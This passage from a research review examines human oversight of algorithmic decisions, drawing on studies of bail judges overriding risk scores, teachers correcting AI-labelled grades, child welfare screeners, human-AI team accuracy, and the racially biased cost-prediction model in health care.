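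Their confidence was misplaced. Predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average when participants could adjust them and by 17.4 when they could not. Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not rubber-stamping them. But a useful reviewer corrects the worst recommendations more often and by more than the others, and these participants did the reverse. They changed 60% of the recommendations that were at least 26 percentiles off and 64% of the others. When they made a change, they moved the worst recommendations by 9.6 percentiles on average and the others by 11.3. However, they had only the nine facts that the model had already used, and they never learned how their earlier predictions had turned out.

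In this experiment, letting people adjust the model therefore led more of them to choose it but made predictions less accurate. Choosing the model more often could not improve accuracy here, because the other person was just as good. In practice, a model is often better, so greater uptake has some value. Suppose the person's predictions were off by *d* percentiles more than the model's. Moving 7% of predictions from the person to the model would then reduce the average error by 0.07 × *d*, while letting people adjust the model would increase it by 0.6. Accuracy would improve overall only if *d* were above 0.6 / 0.07, or about 8.6 percentiles, so the person would have to be off by 26 percentiles rather than 17. This assumes that the 7-point rise stays the same as the gap widens, but it suggests that an organisation whose staff are only slightly worse than its model could easily lose more accuracy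 from their adjustments than it gains from more of them using the model.

One possible remedy is to allow only small adjustments. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people's preference for an algorithm they could modify depended little on how much they could modify it. A narrow limit might therefore keep most people willing to use the algorithm while reducing the damage from their adjustments, though it would also prevent a well-informed reviewer from correcting a large error. Explaining the model seems to be a poor substitute for letting people adjust it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, showing users how each input contributed to a prediction made them only slightly more willing to choose the model, and the increase was not statistically significant.

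### Before and after the outcome

In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022), participants chose whether a person or an algorithm would make a decision about their own earnings, whereas Sele and Chugunova's participants chose a source of advice. Most of the 362 participants earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. The researchers put them in pairs, and the chosen decision-maker could redistribute each pair's tokens. The person was an uninvolved participant who received a flat fee and an instruction to be fair. The algorithm used survey answers from 506 people about how they would divide such earnings. If a pair disagreed about who should decide, the computer picked one of their choices at random.

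Participants chose the algorithm about 63% of the time. Fear of human bias does not seem to explain this preference. In some sessions, everyone could see which of two paintings the others preferred, which is a standard way to create weak group loyalties. This gave the human decision-maker a possible reason to favour one side, but the preference for the algorithm did not change.

However, once participants saw what had happened to their tokens, they were more satisfied with human decisions. In within-person comparisons, those who could choose rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale for both satisfaction and fairness. Across all sessions, the differences were 0.17 points for satisfaction and 0.12 for fairness, and neither was significant at the usual threshold.

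People can prefer the algorithm beforehand and the human's decisions afterwards without contradicting themselves. They first choose between two decision-makers based on what they expect of each, and an impartial rule sounds attractive. Once they see how the money was actually divided, they can judge what is wrong with that division. The algorithm treated each type of token separately, so it might redistribute what someone had earned by effort but not winnings from the coin toss. Participants tolerated principles of fairness they did not share, but they rated divisions that followed no consistent principle 1.4 points less fair. The algorithm produced such divisions 12% of the time, compared with 5% for humans.

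This flaw explains only a little of the difference in satisfaction. An inconsistent division lowered satisfaction by 0.76 points, so seven more per 100 decisions would lower the average by about 0.05. The researchers had already adjusted for inconsistency when they estimated the 0.17-point advantage for humans. Some of that advantage may arise because being judged by a person felt different from what participants expected when they chose.

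Losing tokens mattered more than who had taken them away. It lowered satisfaction by about half a point and perceived fairness by 0.7, to a similar extent whether a human or the algorithm had decided. In the experiments in *For Me or Against Me?*, by contrast, people thought an unfavourable decision fairer if an AI had made it. Similarly, in a laboratory experiment by Corgnet, described in *The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025), workers reacted worse to being dismissed by a human than by an algorithm. The rejected courier might therefore resent a human decision more than an automated one, or might not care which it was, whatever she would have told the bank when she applied.

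Participants who had earned more than their partners through effort or talent were more likely to choose the human. This does not fit well with the prediction, based on Thibaut and Walker's disputants, that people with a strong case will be happy to let a model decide. These participants may have hoped that a person would respect their work, even though that person saw only the token counts and could not hear from them.

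### Whose control it is

The human in the loop can be the person using the system or someone else. The forecasters in Zurich controlled their own predictions, while the savings bank's customers relied on a banker to control the AI's advice. The courier would depend on a loan officer who works for the bank. Evidence that users accept an algorithm they can adjust themselves therefore does not show that she would accept one the officer can adjust.

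Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, compared users' own control with control by a third party, although in an imaginary hiring task rather than one with real consequences. Their 181 participants played team leaders who rated three job applicants, saw a recommendation and then rated each applicant again. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards a recommendation:

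weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (recommendation − first rating)

Someone who first rates an applicant at 60, sees a recommendation of 80 and moves to 65 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully.

| Source of the recommendation | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.06 |
| AI, after the participant has set its priorities | 0.30 |
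| Colleague who used the AI | 0.25 |
| AI, after an experienced colleague has verified its recommendations | 0.33 |

Only verification by a colleague differed significantly from the AI alone after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.011, against a threshold of 0.0125). Personal control had almost the same average as verification, so this result does not show that only verification works. In a direct comparison, personal control differed from the two arrangements with a colleague by 0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.18, so either could still have a sizeable advantage. The reported test statistics also imply 187 participants rather than 181, which matters more because the verification result passed the threshold so narrowly.

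The researchers had scripted the recommendations, so the priorities that participants set had no effect on them, and no colleague had verified them. Participants still gave the advice more weight. An organisation could probably get some of the same effect by offering settings that don't change the recommendations.

### Human trainers when money is at stake

Setting an AI's priorities is closer to training than to reviewing individual decisions. Among experiments that pay people for good decisions, the one by Kornowicz and Thommes is the clearest test of the human role at training time. They found that users relied about equally on models whose inputs came from experts, an algorithm or both. They also cite a study by Kawaguchi in which workers were more receptive to a system's advice if it took their own predictions into account. But in both studies, users could reject the advice.

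Strobel's experiment puts participants closer to the position of a decision subject and varies when a human sets the rule. She paired 508 people online as workers and managers. Each worker had 120 points, worth a cent each, and could give any number of them to the manager, who received double that amount. The worker earned a 120-point bonus if the contribution reached a threshold that the manager set. In the automated process, the manager set the threshold at the design stage, before seeing the contribution, as someone who configures an algorithm must. In the other process, the manager set it at decision time, after seeing the contribution.

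Workers contributed about 11 points less under the automated process, a substantial drop given that the average contribution that counted was 58. Yet they did not rate the process as significantly less fair or report trusting it less. Each worker rated only the process that applied to them, and the fairness question had only two possible answers, so the study could have missed a small difference in opinion. Strobel links the lower contributions to workers' expectations about the threshold. Chugunova and Luhan report that workers in an earlier version of the study expected the automated threshold to be lower. If the same was true here, workers gave less because they thought less would be enough, and their behaviour is not a sign of distrust.

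People affected by an algorithm's decisions respond to some of its trainer's choices. Strobel describes experiments by Dargnies and colleagues in which workers chose whether a manager or an algorithm would make a hiring decision about them. They chose the algorithm more often if they knew it ignored gender. However, the experiments varied what the algorithm considered but not who made that choice.

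No published experiment appears to have both varied whether humans trained a system and given the people affected by its decisions a real stake in them. Chugunova and Luhan came close, because their algorithm learned from hundreds of people's views about fairness. But every participant who could choose the algorithm read the same description of it, so nobody knows whether learning from people helped make it popular. Researchers could find out by telling only half the participants where the algorithm's rules came from and keeping its decisions the same.

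## Measured performance: do reviewers and trainers make decisions better?

To find out whether a reviewer improves decisions, researchers have to know which decisions were right. Bail records, like lending records, lack some of this information, because a defendant who stays in jail has no chance to miss a hearing. The most detailed study of overrides had to work around the missing information to measure reviewers' performance.

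### Judges who override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

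Comparing the judges' misconduct rates directly would confuse skill with leniency, since a judge who releases nearly everyone takes on riskier defendants than one who releases few. The researchers therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they ask what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores:

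effect of discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate among those the algorithm would have released

A positive number means the judge's discretion made decisions less accurate. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but prefers to release more or fewer of them, scores zero.

Court records contain the first rate but not the second, because the algorithm's 80% includes some people the judge detained. The researchers can estimate the second rate because cases are assigned to judges effectively at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so the judges see similar people but release different shares of them. If a judge released all the defendants with scores below some cutoff, court records would show the misconduct rate of the whole group. Where no judge released all of them, the researchers plot each judge's release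 rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fit a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. There, the line gives a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. Repeating this for other cutoffs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges chose.

On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The misconduct rate among the people they released was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the rate, but because the judges released only 83% of defendants, it would also have raised the number of incidents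 from about 132 to about 147 per 1,000 defendants.

The 90% figure is more precise than the 69% figure, with a standard error of 6 points rather than 14. The share of judges who do worse than chance, estimated at 69%, could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. Both figures also depend on the extended line. Ignoring the random assignment and assuming only the best or the worst about every detained defendant would put the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%. But the result holds under several other ways of drawing the line. The most cautious extends it only as far as the most lenient judge, and still finds that at least 87% of judges do worse than the algorithm.

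A judge might also look inaccurate because she was pursuing another aim. Here the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. The same method could lead researchers to mistake different priorities for a lack of skill where decision-makers may legitimately weigh several aims, as in sentencing, university admissions or lending at a bank that wants loan officers to consider the customer's interest as well as repayment.

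### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify all of the 10% with confidence, so Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into those who very probably did worse than the algorithm and the rest. The first group raised the misconduct rate by 3.5 percentage points relative to the algorithm, and the second lowered it by 1.5. Judges who did well in the first half of the period also tended to do well in the second, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck.

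The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. They had no more experience, and their politics and legal training were similar. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this could easily be a coincidence, since it was the only significant result among eight characteristics and its p-value was close to 0.04.

The better and weaker judges used the facts in the algorithm, such as prior arrests, in almost the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with no telephone number or with an address in another state, though neither fact predicted much. After they heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts,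 while the better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

In theory, the best reason for a reviewer to override the system is having information it lacks. The bail results support this, but they also show that such information can make a reviewer's decisions worse, because most judges had extra facts and added noise by using them.

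The judges also differed from a loan officer who phones the courier, because they generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The hearing took place by video link, usually lasted less than five minutes and rarely included a question to the defendant. The study therefore measures review of a file. A judge who had asked why a defendant missed an earlier court date might have learned something useful, or might only have had more noise to react to.

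Angelova and colleagues cite earlier research with similar findings. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat were not justified by measurable differences between patients.

### Wrong grades with an AI label

Bail data show the net effect of all a judge's overrides. To see which mistakes reviewers miss, researchers can give them an output that contains a known error. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Either four answers were correct, making the fair grade 8, or only one was, making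 it 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the other half that an AI system had. The teachers then entered their own grade.

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair grade. The table shows how far the teachers' final grades were from the fair grade on average.

| Error in the original grade | Colleague's grade | AI's grade | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
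|---|---|---|---|
| Three points too low | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Three points too high | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade was too low, teachers left it further from a fair grade if it was labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. The adjusted difference was 0.30, or 22% of the gap that remained under the colleague label. When the grade was too high, the label had no detectable effect, although the interval includes an effect as large as the first one. Many teachers didn't fully correct the grade under either label, even with the answers marked for them, and this mattered more than the grade's source. They also left larger errors when a correction meant taking points away from the student.

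The first row is worrying for someone in the courier's position, because an unjustified refusal is an error that is too harsh. If loan officers behave like these teachers, they will be slower to correct a model's mistake in her case than a colleague's. It is uncertain whether they do, because the teachers were grading an imaginary student in a short survey for a €0.50 donation to charity, and had less reason to take care than someone who has to answer for a real decision.

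The researchers argue that a harsh AI seems competent, as strict human critics sometimes do, and they attribute 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability. But teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice. The evidence that the label changed the grades is much stronger than the evidence for why it did.

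Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Goulas and colleagues found larger effects among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain. The results give no reason to assume that people who know technology well make better overseers.

### Whose decision, and who takes the blame

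Reviewers do not always defer more to a machine than to a person. *Human Oversight and Aversion to AI Redistributive Decisions* (2025), by Damiano Paoli, an economist at the University of Bologna, describes an experiment in which people reviewed decisions about other people's pay. Two workers did a task, and one of them received a bonus, either for performing better or by luck. A third party, either a person or ChatGPT-4.1, knew why the bonus had been given and could redistribute the money. About 300 Americans then reviewed such divisions. They saw how the money had been split and whether a human or an AI had split it, but they could change the division only after paying a small fee to learn whether the bonus had been earned.

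Reviewers were no more likely to overrule the AI's decisions than a human's, according to Paoli's *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (2026), and their beliefs about how the AI decided made no difference. They intervened in about a third of cases. The experiment was large enough to reliably detect a gap of about five percentage points, but it could have missed a smaller tendency to defer to either source. The result also does not show that reviewers caught unfair decisions, because they had to decide whether to look before they knew what was wrong. Paoli has registered a second experiment that removes this uncertainty by telling reviewers at the start whether the bonus was earned or due to luck.

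Outside the laboratory, reviewers also have reputations to protect. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a period in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change how exposed judges are to blame. If a released person is arrested again, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it, while one who went against it cannot. Training judges to spot errors would not remove this kind of deference, because a judge may spot the error and still follow the recommendation to avoid blame.

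Reviewers may change with practice too. The teachers in Goulas and colleagues' study each reviewed one grade, while a loan officer may review thousands of files. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They propose measuring a habituation effect by comparing people who have had the algorithm's help all along with people receiving it for the first time at the same point. A short trial will overstate how well reviewers perform after a year if they slowly stop checking, and understate it if they slowly learn where the model fails.

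### Can reviewers tell a good output from a bad one?

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), the technology policy scholar Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen tested whether people can judge a model's accuracy, as any useful reviewer must. Online workers predicted whether defendants would commit misconduct before trial or whether borrowers would repay a loan, with a statistical model's prediction to help them. The workers could not reliably judge the model's accuracy or their own, and they did not rely on the model more when it performed better. Their responses to it also showed racial bias. In terms of the error formula, they had little ability to catch a larger share of errors without also overturning more right answers.

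These participants were novices, so the result may understate what a trained officer can do, though most of the bail judges, who were not novices, did no better.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people make better decisions when an AI explains its recommendations. It used tasks at which people and the AI were about equally accurate, such as judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and teams given explanations were no more accurate than teams shown only how confident the AI was. A reason for a wrong answer can be as persuasive as a reason for a right one, especially to someone who lacks the information to check it. An explanation may help the courier more than the officer, because she knows her own income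 and the officer may not.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of explanation, which warned people about the model's possible ethnic bias. Forty-eight Americans decided whether to grant parole to people from a real set of criminal records, which the researchers had altered to remove links between race and reoffending. Participants decided alone, with an AI's recommendation, or with a recommendation and a chart of the model's bias. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and the charts were randomly generated.

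Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. Participants agreed with the AI 59% of the time without the warning chart and 57% with it, a difference well within chance, so the chart did not measurably reduce automation bias. The researchers' main claim is about fairness. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates fell from 27 percentage points when participants decided alone to 17 with the AI and 11 with both the AI and the chart.

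Most of that fall could come from the unequal numbers of decisions. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and the researchers measured the size of each person's gap, ignoring which group it favoured. Someone who is right 60% of the time for both groups will still show a gap by chance, and a larger one when there are fewer decisions. Chance alone would produce average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter significantly, but the gaps they observed are close to what an unbiased group would have shown. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of decisions would settle the question. Until then, the experiment gives little reason to think that a warning about bias makes reviewers fairer.

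### Call screeners who noticed wrong scores

The strongest evidence for reviewers comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of facts from public records into a risk score, with guidelines that strongly encourage an investigation when the score is very high. Because of a technical fault, the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. Researchers could later work out the correct score, so they could test whether experienced staff notice a machine's mistakes.

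Reviewers often made decisions better. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that hotline workers changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, but were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. A later paper with the same title (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) returns to the same hotline and the value of letting staff override misestimated scores.

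The call workers had two advantages over most participants in experiments. They had heard the call, which the tool did not use, and they could look at the records behind the score. A very high score for a family with no history of contact with the agency would have looked odd to anyone who checked. The novices who worked with Green and Chen's models had only a few facts about a stranger.

However, the study defines error more narrowly than the bail study does. It counts a score as wrong only if it differs from what the tool should have displayed, so a correct score can still be wrong about a child. Such errors also stand out in individual cases, much as a mistyped income would. If the tool systematically overrated the risk in poor families, every score would be correct by this definition, and the workers would have no odd cases to notice. The hotline study therefore shows that reviewers can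 catch malfunctions, which is a good reason to have them, but not whether they can catch a model's ordinary biases.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to study how they respond to scores that are working as intended. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. This may be sensible, since a mid-range score gives them little information, but it means that an error that moves a family from the middle to the top will have far more influence than an equally large error within the middle.

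### When people and AI do better together

Findings about judges and call screeners may not hold for other work, so it helps to look across many tasks. In a 2021 review, Hemmer and colleagues found 53 articles that reported results for people alone, an algorithm alone and the two together. The combination did best in only 16 of them.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. An organisation that compares its assisted staff only with unassisted staff will therefore usually find an improvement, and may never discover that the AI alone would have done better.

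The average hides an important split. When people were more accurate than the AI, adding the AI tended to produce a team better than either. When the AI was more accurate, adding people tended to make its results worse. Two of the experiments happen to involve AI systems that were both right 73% of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
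| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who knew birds could recognise when the AI was wrong, so they used its help only where they were unsure. People who could barely distinguish fake reviews from real ones couldn't tell which of the AI's answers to change. The gains and losses fit the theory that reviewers need some way to tell which disagreements with the AI to act on, and that they most often get it from being generally accurate at the task themselves.

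The better judges' use of extra facts suggests that such information also helps. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) with professional radiologists, in which AI predictions did not improve the average diagnosis unless the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient. The kind of task matters too. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses mainly in tasks where people chose between options, a category that includes nearly all decisions about loans, jobs or bail. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text, showed more promise.

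The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between 2020 and 2023, and AI systems have become much more capable since. AI alone probably now outperforms a person alone on more tasks, and on those tasks a reviewer is more likely to reduce accuracy, unless the reviewer has information that the AI lacks.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring a reviewer may do harm if most reviewers cannot do what the law requires of them. The paper examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some require that officials keep the discretion to override the algorithm, and some require that oversight be "meaningful".

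People do not reliably notice a model's errors, they defer to it when they shouldn't, and their overrides often make decisions less accurate or less fair. Asking officials for meaningful oversight does not change this, because it does not give them the ability to provide it.

The second step in the argument is political. An agency that wants to use a flawed or controversial algorithm can answer its critics by promising that a human will check every decision. This promise makes the system look safe enough to adopt without settling whether it should be making such decisions at all. When the system goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to stop it. On this view, requiring human review protects the organisation at the expense of its frontline staff and the people it judges.

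Research since 2022 has mostly strengthened the first step. The bail study is better evidence than Green had, because it concerns experienced judges and real outcomes. The second step has less direct support, since nobody has measured how many agencies adopted a bad system because a rule let them promise oversight. But the experiments on trust show that the mechanism is plausible. Savings bank customers followed an AI's advice more often when a banker had the final say, even though the banker's advice was no more accurate.

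One reply is that Green generalises from people in poor conditions. The call screeners, by contrast, had and used their own information, experience and authority to disagree. Faas and colleagues make the same point more generally with four requirements for an effective overseer, and few participants in the failed experiments met all four. Wang and Baiocchi similarly caution that a null result in a trial of algorithmic assistance may reflect poor delivery of the assistance, so a reviewer who misses errors on a badly designed screen might catch them on a better one.

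This reply is right about what reviewers can do, but it doesn't refute much of Green's case. The policies Green criticises apply to all reviewers, including those with 72 seconds and a button marked "confirm". If these policies work only under demanding conditions, they need to require those conditions.

Defenders of oversight can also object that accuracy is only one of its purposes, since it can give people a hearing and someone to hold responsible. These benefits depend on the official listening or being answerable, and they do not justify telling the public that a human will catch the errors. An agency could honestly defend a reviewer as a way to show people respect and still need another way to control mistakes.

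Green would replace these requirements with a burden of proof on agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision and that the planned form of oversight works in practice, then submit that evidence to public scrutiny. Green does not propose leaving people with fully automated decisions and no one to turn to, which is the most practical objection to abolishing the requirements. For bail in Angelova and colleagues' city, such a test might have blocked the existing arrangement, in which any judge could override the algorithm for any reason. It would not necessarily have favoured automation, because the evidence would also have shown that a few judges improved on the algorithm.

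### How much a trainer can change

Researchers have measured reviewers far more often than trainers. When they study the training stage, they usually compare models and say little about the people who built them. Angelova and colleagues' data allow two comparisons between models, and both help in judging the value of human work during training.

The city's algorithm was a simple points system. The researchers used the same inputs to build a more sophisticated model that combined many small decision trees. At the same release rates, it lowered the misconduct rate by an average of 0.4 percentage points, much less than the 2.4 points that the judges' discretion added. In this court, improving the model would have achieved less than changing who could override it and when. But a trainer who repaired a badly flawed model could achieve far more.

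In the second comparison, the researchers trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the facts that the original algorithm used. Like many hiring models, it learned from human judgement instead of outcomes. It performed slightly worse than the city's algorithm, so the judges' habits contained some predictable mistakes. But the version that imitated the weaker judges did much better than those judges, because it had learned how they usually weighed the facts and left out their reactions to events such as a violent case the day before.

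The version that imitated the better judges was no better than the one that imitated the weaker judges. The better judges were good because they used information outside the data, and a model cannot learn to use a fact that nobody recorded. Similarly, if a bank trained a model on its best loan officer's past decisions, the model might copy how she reads an income statement. But it couldn't use what she learned on the phone unless somebody recorded that information for every applicant and added it to the model's inputs.

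### People who know they are training an AI

Using human decisions as training data also assumes that people decide the same way whether or not a machine is learning from them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Rejecting an unfair offer therefore costs the second player money. The researchers told only some participants that their responses would train an AI to make proposals in the game.

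Across five experiments, people who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers. They gave up money to teach it to be fair, even when they could not expect to benefit from it later. When participants returned to play again and learned that their choices would no longer train anything, those who had trained the AI before still rejected more unfair offers than the others.

The resulting data don't accurately show how people ordinarily play, so a model trained on them would predict more rejections than would actually occur. This bias is a flaw in a model meant to predict behaviour. But for a system meant to make fair offers, people who are deliberately teaching fairness may be better trainers than people who are thinking about their own earnings.

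The wording of a labelling task can cause a similar confusion. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues had people label material such as photographs of dogs for a rule about aggressive pets. Some said whether the rule had been broken, while others said only whether the features it mentioned were present, such as an aggressive-looking dog. The second group's answers implied more violations, because people make allowances when they know they are judging a breach. Models trained on the descriptions were harsher than the human judgement they were supposed to reproduce, and would have been even if every labeller had worked conscientiously.

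Neither experiment involved lending, and people playing for small sums may behave differently from staff who label files all day. But both suggest that a bank should find out what its trainers thought they were doing. An underwriter who knows that her decisions will train a model might refuse borderline applicants to make the model stricter, or approve them to make it more lenient. Her records would look like ordinary lending decisions in either case.

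The problem becomes harder when reviewers' overrides serve as new training data. The loan officer who reverses the courier's loan refusal is then both deciding the courier's case and training the model. If the officer behaves like the participants in the ultimatum game, she may decide the case differently to influence what the model learns, and may keep doing so after the bank stops collecting the data.

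## What the records of deployed systems show about each stage

The closest thing to a direct comparison between reviewers and trainers comes from a large American academic hospital. It used a commercial risk score to pick patients with complex health needs for a programme of extra support, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the hospital's primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They had the scores, the data behind them, the patients' later health and costs, and the enrolment decisions, so they could examine both the model's flaw and what doctors did about it.

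### Predicting cost instead of illness

The developer wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but trained the model to predict the cost of each patient's care. Cost seemed a reasonable target because sick people generally need more expensive care, and it was the usual choice in the industry. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues mention possible reasons including transport, work and childcare demands, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

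The model had no data on race and predicted cost accurately. But the list was meant to rank patients by need, and ranking them by predicted cost placed Black patients too low. Among patients at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

A tester who compared the model's predictions with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The fault appeared only when somebody compared the scores with the patients' health.

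To measure the bias, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side of that cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which is not available to a model in advance, so 46.5% indicates the size of the bias rather than what a better model would have achieved.

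### What the doctors changed

The score only partly determined enrolment. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th, it gave primary care doctors information from the patient's records and asked them to consider enrolment. The programme eventually enrolled 1.3% of the sample, or about 1,300 cases, counting each patient once per year. The table compares actual enrolment with four rules the researchers simulated.

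| Enrolment rule | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Sickest by prediction among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The random rule enrols as many people at each level of the score as the hospital did, but ignores everything else about them. Compared with this rule, actual enrolment raised the Black share by 0.9 percentage points, or about 12 people. Choosing the sickest patients at each level would have raised it by 8.6 points. The doctors therefore closed about a tenth of the gap that they could have closed without departing from the score:

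share of gap closed = (19.2 − 18.3) / (26.9 − 18.3) ≈ 10%

The share is 8% when measured against a model that ranks everyone by predicted health. It rises to 17% if the starting point is the 17.2% that would result from selecting the people with the highest predicted costs, but this also credits doctors with enrolling people with lower scores, even if someone else was responsible.

Even the 0.9 points could easily be due to chance, since Obermeyer and colleagues report a p-value of 0.83. With about 1,300 enrolments, the margin of error is roughly two points, so doctors may have closed anywhere from none to a third of the gap.

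The doctors did less well on the measure in the last column of the table. The patients they enrolled had no more chronic illness than a random selection of patients with similar scores would have had. Like the bail judges, the doctors had information beyond the score, but it did not visibly improve their selection.

The doctors may have been looking for something else, such as patients who would cooperate with the programme. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters, including where a patient's doctor practised, so not every choice in the first row was a doctor's. The model's error was systematic, which made it hard to spot from one patient's records. A patient whom the model had wrongly placed below the 55th percentile would not have come up for consideration.

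### What a different target would have done

Obermeyer and colleagues then repeated the trainer's job with three models, trained in the same way and still without data on race, but each predicting a different outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients with the top 3% of scores when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

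The third model's highest-ranked patients accounted for a smaller share of all costs than the cost model's (12.1%, compared with 16.5%). A hospital that mainly wants to find expensive patients therefore has some reason to keep cost as the target. But the evidence suggests that such programmes don't reduce total costs, and the third model's top group had more of the illness that the programme exists to manage (14.8% of active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5%).

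The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own national data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Replacing the target with an index that combined predicted health and cost cut this figure by 84%, to 7,758.

The 84% measures excess illness at a given score rather than enrolment, so it can't be compared directly with the doctors' 10%. Measured by the Black share of enrolment, the doctors added 0.9 percentage points to what a random choice would have produced, and ranking by predicted health would have added 10.9. The doctors' figure reflects actual decisions, but the ranking figure is hypothetical, and doctors would also have responded to the new scores, perhaps undoing some of the improvement.

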